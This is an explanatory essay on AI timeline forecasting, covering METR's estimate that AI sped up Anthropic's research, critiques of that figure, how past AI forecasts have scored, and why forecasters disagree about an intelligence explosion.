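Suppose a forecaster had fully trusted the model, giving 4% to a true figure of at least 1.7. Suppose an investigation like METR's would report such a figure 60% of the time if it were true, and 15% of the time if it were not. Her probability after the report should be

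(0.04 × 0.60) / (0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.15) = 14%

If she put the chance of a false alarm at only 2%, the answer would be 56%. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast a lot, so they must have trusted METR's judgment a lot or their own model rather little. They had other evidence too, but called METR's report the biggest single influence.

They now all think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. They tried several calculations for SAR.

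| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| extend the growth in staff's self-reported speed-up | mid-2028 |
| extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| extend the growth in speed-up for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that better software alone can sustain an explosion | some time in 2027 |
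| the AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match an acceleration of 1.7× | February 2027 |

The last method is to run the model many times with different settings and discard the runs that don't fit. With Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs would remain, so the February date comes from outcomes that the model's builders had thought improbable. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2× in May 2026, the dates became later. They wrote the post quickly and said they could not yet tell why the model had failed.

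### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger speed-up in the researchers' work. Suppose training compute and better methods each used to supply half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. If methods used to supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

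Better methods need experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra allowed for some uncertainty and estimated four to nine times. Researchers find the easiest ideas first, and keeping up a faster pace takes more and more work, so she raised the figure to about ten, the equivalent of every researcher doing ten days' work in one.

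Anthropic's staff had reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up in informal polls, which fits surprisingly well. If better AI brings still larger speed-ups, and those lead to still better AI, what Cotra calls the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely agreed with METR's findings, then changed his mind. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, tests the self-reports by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. The test uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which

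progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI made every researcher seven times faster, progress would speed up by a factor of 7^0.55, or about 2.9. Anthropic would have to lose 91% of the computers it uses for experiments to slow down by the same factor. It should therefore prefer losing that much compute to losing its AI, and by a similar argument it should prefer losing 98% of its researchers. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's staff would make either choice.

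OpenAI asked its researchers almost exactly this. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. In Greenblatt's model, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, enough to raise the overall pace of progress by 10–12%. GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the answers understate how much AI helps compared with having none. But GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, only two months after METR's baseline ends, so the answers cover most of the period in which Anthropic sped up, and they are hard to reconcile with a speed-up of seven or twelve times.

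In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied on a staff survey. It concluded that the results provided little evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also treated the October polls as very loose evidence.

Kwa, a METR researcher, has argued that a large rise in Anthropic's code output need not mean an equal rise in research, though some of his colleagues disagree. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and the rest of the work can't go faster, even instant programming would only double what the researcher gets done.

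### Computers for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, having twice the expected research compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even without any help from AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks Anthropic very likely gave its researchers more compute, because a company would want to do so when its researchers become more productive. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this extra compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to below 50%.

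Anthropic has not published how much research compute it had, so this is an inference about what a sensible company would do. The source of the acceleration matters for forecasting, even if one could argue that AI deserves some of the credit when it is the reason for buying the extra computers. Software can improve as fast as people and AI have ideas, but computers have to be manufactured. If experiments accounted for half of the acceleration, sustaining it would take ever more chips, and the feedback loop would be slower than the November calculations assume.

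If AI's share were half, the result would fall from 1.72 to 1.45. The result also depends on which models are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the total acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the result is 1.32. METR offered two explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

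Google DeepMind's recovery is another reason to doubt that AI-driven research already determines which company is ahead. Six months before November, its public models were well behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Tadepalli, like many others, had thought it wouldn't catch up. By November, its Gemini 4 models were competitive. That would be surprising if better internal AI had been giving the leaders a large and growing advantage, although OpenAI and Anthropic may still have better models they haven't released.

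### Missing evidence

Most of the evidence that could settle these arguments is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did this to avoid helping other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of progress in methods and details of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Cotra had not seen the evidence either.

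METR's reputation is some reason to trust its work here. It took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, published a table of what it could not discuss, and acknowledged that many of the hidden findings had more than one plausible interpretation. But the date depends on a 1.7× figure, which was derived in two steps from an 80% figure that began as an uncertain guess. Months earlier, in a RAND review, Sarma and colleagues had asked for independent specialists to scrutinize influential AI forecasting models as hard as they would a climate model. They also wanted these specialists to have no ties to the companies whose future they predict.

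### From AI research to everything else

Even if SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI might not follow quickly. METR's figures cover tasks with clear answers, and an AI that excels at machine learning may still lack the data to learn medicine, management or diplomacy, where results are slow and hard to score. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but isn't sure of it, and stresses that METR's findings are not evidence for or against it.

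The reply is that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could work on this problem, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI or superintelligence. An SAR might invent ways to learn from less data, but it can't speed up a five-year drug trial, so the argument is stronger for some fields than for others.

Mowshowitz nevertheless puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project does, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. When progress speeds up further progress, small differences in acceleration lead to large differences in forecast dates. In the three-number uplift model, a doubling time of 3.6 months instead of five makes the forecast date for the automated coder six months earlier, and the survey data isn't precise enough to distinguish between those two doubling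 times.

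## How accurate have these forecasts been?

Nobody can score a forecast of superintelligence yet, except to mark it wrong if its date passes without superintelligence arriving. Forecasts of nearer events can be checked, and since about 2021 most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tests. In mathematics, their predicted dates were often more than a decade too late. They overestimated some of AI's effects outside the tests and underestimated others. The heads of AI companies mostly expected developments a little too soon.

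### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group of forecasters assigned to the actual outcomes.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
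|---|---|---|
| the score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| the score it reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| the score it reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. It is (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, the worst possible score is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% gets (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84, hardly better.

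On each question, the experts assigned the true outcome 2.2 to 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four probably reflect the same surprise at how quickly language models improved, so the experts' real advantage is much smaller.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, which made their AI forecasts more accurate.

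Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend.

An older tournament, on the prediction site Metaculus, was entirely about AI progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where the true value fell within the site's forecast for 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. If forecasters aren't biased toward high or low values, true values should fall in the top tenth of the forecast about as often as in any other tenth. Prieto found no sign of such a bias over the whole set.

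But two errors cancelled out. Forecasters expected too little progress on tests, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Prieto wasn't sure the second error had much to do with AI, since one of the computing measures was the speed of the TOP500 supercomputers, which mostly run simulations. About 30% of the forecasts did no better than spreading probability evenly over the range of possible answers.

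### One year ahead

People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them fairly new to the field. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, much sooner than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the respondents' median answers with the results.

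| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
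| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks better than it was because some people answered after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and raised their forecasts in response. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3 had by the end of 2024 already beaten the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement.

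The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The respondents were among the most enthusiastic forecasters, yet they expected only about half the actual figure. This was partly because they started from an out-of-date number, since the three companies' revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold.

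### Grading *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the numerical predictions in their *AI 2027* scenario. They calculated a pace for each quantity, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the leading company in the scenario was worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI took about six months to reach that valuation, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

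In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind, reaching 74.5% in mid-2025 when the scenario had predicted 85%. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion for OpenAI against a predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which curve counts as the prediction, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error.

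The total also depends on how the results are averaged. Taking each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this was a worse guide than averaging by category. In July 2026, with more data, they revised the 65% figure to about 75%. By November, their group judged that Anthropic was ahead of the scenario, largely because of METR's estimate.

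If AI progresses at 65% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would still arrive far earlier than most AI researchers predicted in 2023. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, counting from publication, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75% between about August 2027 and late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing and staff to slow down, so their own 65% calculation gave mid-2028 to mid-2030. All these dates assume that progress on the things measured in 2025 carries over to the much harder steps that come later, which the grading can't test.

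### Eighteen months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, compared several groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders expected slightly faster progress. As a rule of thumb, things the leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen months.

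Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still too cautious. In 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the experts' average forecast, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

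LEAP's forecasts of time horizons went out of date especially fast. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel estimated the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

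The same experts gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the superforecasters by 2028. AI may already have reached it. GPT-6 Astra's horizon at 50% reliability is about a working week. If its 80% horizon is still a fifth of that, as in METR's original data, it is about eight hours. Both numbers are rough.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether that would last, so many of his forecasts assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% can take as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that has risen only from 2% to 4% may soon rise quickly.

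Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd chose which forecasts to review, and several are about tests that other scoring exercises also cover, so his review isn't fully independent evidence.

Todd's favorable verdict on company leaders warrants some caution. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions that have come due and counts four as misses, including Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code and Sam Altman's that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025. The site is anonymous and picks the most publicized predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of anyone's accuracy. It also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, while Todd's rule of thumb allows for the delay.

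How accurate a vague prediction seems depends a lot on who grades it. *AI 2027* said that AIs in 2025 would "function more like employees", which is close to what Altman said. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that passage of their own scenario as fairly accurate.

### Mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 it had recognised a solution to only one. Several groups have forecast when AI might solve another of them, but they asked different questions.

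The AI Impacts survey of 2023 asked when AI could solve a Millennium problem or another long-standing problem without further human input. The answer was 27 years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem or "substantially assist" in solving one. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires that an AI solve the problem independently and that the proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, explained his answers to LEAP's question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

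| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | 50% by about 2050 |
| over 1,000 AI researchers, cited by Todd | December 2024 | about 2054 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | January 2025 | possibly within 12 to 18 months |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Mayland | 2025 | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
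| Todd | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |
| Metaculus (17 forecasters) | mid-2026 | December 2035 |

In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs.

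A straight line between the LEAP experts' figures for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in about mid-2038, nearly thirteen years after the survey, but the first solution took one year. Hassabis was the closest, about two months too early, though he was talking about his own company and a rival did it first.

The Riemann proof doesn't clearly meet the AI Impacts wording, because Alpöge was involved throughout. OpenAI's other results fit it better. In October 2026 the company released solutions or progress on 372 open problems, and Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that its model had mostly worked from a single prompt. If at least one of the solved problems was as long-standing as the survey question required, AI reached the milestone about 24 years before the researchers' median date.

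AI had solved two Millennium problems by November 2026, but forecasters who thought it wouldn't solve one by 2027 will still score well. LEAP's question follows the Clay Institute's rules, which require publication in a recognised outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The LEAP experts' 10% for 2027 will therefore count as slightly too high. Mayland set his 2027 figure near zero because of these rules, not because he thought the mathematics was out of reach.

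The forecasters' reasons are more informative than their scores. Those who gave low chances often argued that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. They said that solving one would require deep new concepts, and many thought it would require a different kind of AI. The warning about new concepts was sensible, but those who expected a different kind of AI were wrong, since Claude is a language model.

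The 2023 survey's nearer dates are harder to check. Researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could, without help, build a payment website from scratch and fine-tune a language model (train an existing one further). Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could get AI to do it within a year of trying. In 2025 the best AI beat the human baseline on RE-Bench, a test that includes fine-tuning a small language model, so the second task was probably feasible by then, which is somewhat earlier than forecast but by far less than 24 years.

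Researchers have also been too optimistic. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later expected dates by 2023 and only three had earlier ones. If the newer forecasts are right, the 2016 respondents expected most of these tasks to be achieved too soon.

### Does this make superintelligence dates too late?

These errors plausibly share a cause, which is a reason to move the dates earlier. If forecasters underestimate AI's progress in mathematics, programming and revenue, they may well underestimate its progress in general, which would make their dates for superintelligence too late. Some late dates also rest on the belief that current methods can't produce original ideas. LEAP's sceptics gave this reason for doubting that AI would solve a Millennium problem, and events since then have counted against it.

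But there is no sensible way to use these errors to correct the AGI forecasts. The LEAP experts expected a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem to take about twelve times as long as it did. In spring 2026, their median forecast for AGI was 24 years away, assuming it comes this century. Dividing that by twelve would give 2028, while a correction based on *AI 2027* would lengthen the wait by a third or a half. The LEAP experts had also already seen some of the recent surprises when they gave their AGI dates.

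People also disagree about more than test scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. They can agree on how quickly test scores will rise and still be decades apart on AGI, because Erdil thinks the scores are a weaker guide to how close AI is to replacing people. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Similarly, the XPT found almost no link between forecasters' short-term accuracy and the risks they saw by 2100.

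Before 1997, by contrast, AI progress was mostly slower than forecast. Simon's date for a computer chess champion was thirty years too early, and every date for human-level AI that had passed by then was too early as well. Kasparov's eventual defeat by a computer showed that playing great chess didn't require general intelligence. Mathematics might not require it either, since AI learns fastest where it gets clear feedback, and a computer can check a proof just as it can tell who has won a game.

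The comparison with chess is limited, however, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and completes some freelance projects to a professional standard. Solving famous problems with a general-purpose model is better evidence of progress towards superintelligence than Deep Blue's win was, although it is weak evidence of ability in management or medicine.

The long list of failed predictions is weaker evidence for late dates than it looks. Until superintelligence arrives, the only forecasts that can be proven wrong are those that gave too early a date, such as 1990. A forecast of 2090 may also be wrong, but nobody can show that it was too late until superintelligence arrives, so the list would look much the same in 2026 whether that were two years away or two hundred.

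How much a forecast should change therefore depends on the reasoning behind it. Someone who expected superintelligence around 2080 because she thought AI wouldn't be able to do original mathematics for decades has lost her main reason and should choose a much earlier date. But if her reason was that AI would master tests long before it could run a company, little so far contradicts her.

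## How early do forecasters now expect it, and why do they disagree?

Individual forecasts from late 2026 range from 2027 to 2040 and later. The earliest come from people who think AI will take over AI research within about a year and then speed it up enormously. Many forecasters who give later dates agree that AI will soon do a lot of that research, but they doubt that the speed-up will last or spread far beyond programming and mathematics.

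### Dates from 2027 to 2040

Kokotajlo's forecast is among the earliest. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), he wrote on X on 11 November that the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen in 2027 after all. In a discussion with Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, he said it was "slightly more likely than not" that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo also gave more than a 50% chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the discussion on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

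Patel summarises this as expecting superintelligence next year, which slightly overstates it. For superintelligence to arrive in 2027, full automation would have to come early enough in the year and then cause a very large acceleration, and Kokotajlo wasn't certain of either. His group puts the probability of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence, also without a slowdown. If nobody slows down, Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

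Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind this autumn; earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

The founders of Google DeepMind also give early dates, but for AGI rather than superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, who defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Shane Legg gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI", an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). His forecast has changed little since late 2023, when he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028.

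In June, Dario Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that "powerful AI" was likely if the scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to the computing power behind it, held for another year or two. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and he called for slower development. Altman and Musk both responded favourably (Karpf, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Altman had said in August that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI.

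As of February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year before, though the median was still much closer than in 2020, when it was fifty years away. The forecast predates METR's November report, which led many other people to choose earlier dates.

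Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and his median for full automation is 2040. Even his timelines have shortened a lot. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, written by someone who hadn't listened to the recording, earlier reported that he expected transformative AI to drive substantial economic growth only after 30 to 35 years or more.

Some researchers doubt that the current path leads to superintelligence. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks AI will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train models on many chips. But he doesn't expect this to make the models "dramatically different in nature".

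| Forecaster | When | What would arrive | Date or odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2026 | superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |
| Jurkovic | November 2026 | superintelligence | median perhaps early 2028 |
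| Amodei | June 2026 | "powerful AI" | likely by mid-2027 to mid-2028, if scaling laws hold |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI, including some robotics | 50% by 2033 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | full automation | median 2040 |

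Nearly everyone in the table expects their milestone well before 2050, the LEAP experts' median for AGI.

### What counts as arrival

Some of these forecasts are closer than their dates suggest, because the forecasters define AGI differently. Hassabis's date is later than Legg's, but he also sets a higher standard. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which very few people could do. Legg's Minimal AGI requires only ordinary human ability, so both could be right if it arrives in 2027 and Hassabis's version arrives two years later.

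Forecasters also use the word "superintelligence" differently. Patel uses it for AI that at least matches the best experts in every field, which is a lower bar than Bostrom's. Mowshowitz even applies it to an AI that can take over AI research alone. He also lists six things people may be predicting when they talk about AI timelines, including the point after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome.

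80,000 Hours, a careers charity, considers Metaculus's four-condition definition too strict because it requires general robotic abilities, which lag behind the rest of AI. The charity also considers it too loose because it doesn't require a system to carry out long projects or have original scientific ideas, so a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

People can also agree on the date of AGI and disagree about what happens next. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI very soon but think it will take a long time to change the physical world. She suggests asking people to imagine that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and to estimate how many years of progress at the old human pace those fields would then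 make each calendar year. Someone who answers "two" expects a very different 2030s from someone who answers "fifty", even if both expect AGI in 2028.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about what Erdil calls a "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion with a roughly fixed supply of computers and real-world data. Such an explosion would continue through many factors of ten before running out, and might fit ten years of progress into six months. Different definitions explain little of the gap between their forecasts, because Patel asked both about the same event.

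Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability, and puts it at 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks companies are close to automating the whole research process, and that doing so will more likely than not speed up progress a lot.

Both men said, fairly, that their probabilities were not hugely different. Erdil's 20% is odds of one to four, so he should move to even odds if he sees evidence that is four times as likely with an explosion coming as without one.

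Yet a fairly modest disagreement about the explosion can put two forecasters' median dates for full automation more than a decade apart. Suppose both agree that an explosion, if there is one, will bring full automation by the end of 2028, and that without one, full automation is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2029 to 2058. One forecaster gives the explosion a 55% chance, so her median falls before 2029. The other gives it 20%, so he needs another 30 percentage points, out of the remaining 80, to reach 50%. He gets there 37.5% of the way through the thirty years, in early 2040.

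That happens to match Erdil's real median, though his reasoning may be quite different. The two forecasters in the example have exactly the same beliefs about a world without an explosion, but their medians are at least eleven years apart. They would seem to disagree about almost everything if we compared only their medians.

Erdil also made predictions that will be easy to check. By next year he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and AI that can control robots to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. He expects rapid progress but doesn't think it implies an explosion.

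### Would faster research keep getting faster?

Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last, and on how much of the work AI can do without more computers. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling in the efficiency of its methods also doubles the amount of research it can do in a month. Suppose too that the first doubling takes 12 months, and each later one needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. Because the AI is then doing research twice as fast, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last: 12 months, 9, 6.75 and so on. The total never exceeds 48 months, so on paper progress becomes infinite within four years, though in reality some limit would stop it first.

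If experiments matter as much as ideas, and the number of computers for running them stays the same, doubling the ideas speeds up research by only the square root of two, about 1.41. Each doubling then takes 1.5 / 1.41, or 1.06 times as long as the last, so progress gradually slows. Even with problems no harder than before, the need for experiments causes this slowdown, which is why forecasters argue so much about computing power.

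Actual companies keep buying computers. In one model of the next few years, compute grows by about 180% a year. That would be more than enough to make the second example accelerate again for as long as the chip supply kept growing.

Patel sees strong evidence that the loop has started. Claude "led" under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in February and more than 26% by August. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and more than $7,000 worth by the end of August. These figures show that the companies rely on AI far more than they did, but they don't measure how much faster research goes as a result.

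METR's report is more direct evidence because it measures results. According to 凤凰网, the score METR used was rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. METR thought other causes had probably contributed to the acceleration at first, and that AI had since become the main cause. That supports Kokotajlo, but it can't settle his disagreement with Erdil, because Anthropic's supply of computers was growing throughout. Nobody has yet seen what happens when AI improves its own methods on a fixed supply.

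### From mathematics to everything else

AI's progress in mathematics did the most to change Patel's mind. It went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Patel quotes an essay in which the philosopher Toby Ord argues that there is very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or discover important new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either.

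He then argues that this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a proof is often valuable mainly for the ideas it leads to. An AI company wants a training method that works, and the field has needed little new theory over the last fifteen years. A tireless system that combines known ideas from many papers and tests them all could therefore be very useful. Patel gives the example of the transformer, which his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented two years earlier because the main ingredients were already known.

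This argument is strongest where tests are cheap and reliable, but tests in AI research often aren't. For example, small experiments understate the transformer's advantage.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, builds this problem into a version of the AI Futures Project's model. Researchers first try ideas in small experiments, then run the best one at full scale. How much of the gain survives the larger run is called "transfer". Even a gain that survives may only raise test scores, so the model also includes "validity", which is how well the measured gain predicts real usefulness. A company can measure transfer fairly easily by running the experiment again at full size. Validity takes much longer to judge, because someone has to use the model for real work and notice what goes wrong.

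The AI Futures Project assumes that AI's research taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. An AI that began level with the average researcher would be better than 99.9% of them after one such year. ronbodkin keeps that rate for transfer but cuts it to half a standard deviation for validity, which would put the same AI ahead of only 69%. This moves TED-AI from June 2027 to February 2029. The lower rate is a guess, so the later date is no better founded than the earlier one. Still, making validity, an essential skill, improve six times more slowly adds only twenty months, because steady gains in everything else make up for much of the weakness in this model.

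A lack of data would be a harder bottleneck to get around. Tom Reed, whom ronbodkin quotes, argues that outside programming, most of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If he is right, AI can become excellent at management only as fast as companies let it manage and record the results.

Lambert expects a similar imbalance. He thinks AI could automate research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, within two to three years, at least for choosing data and model designs. He expects training and running models to become much cheaper. He also thinks the exercises that companies buy to train AI could easily be improved, because so many are poor. But he says all this could happen without AI gaining economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding.

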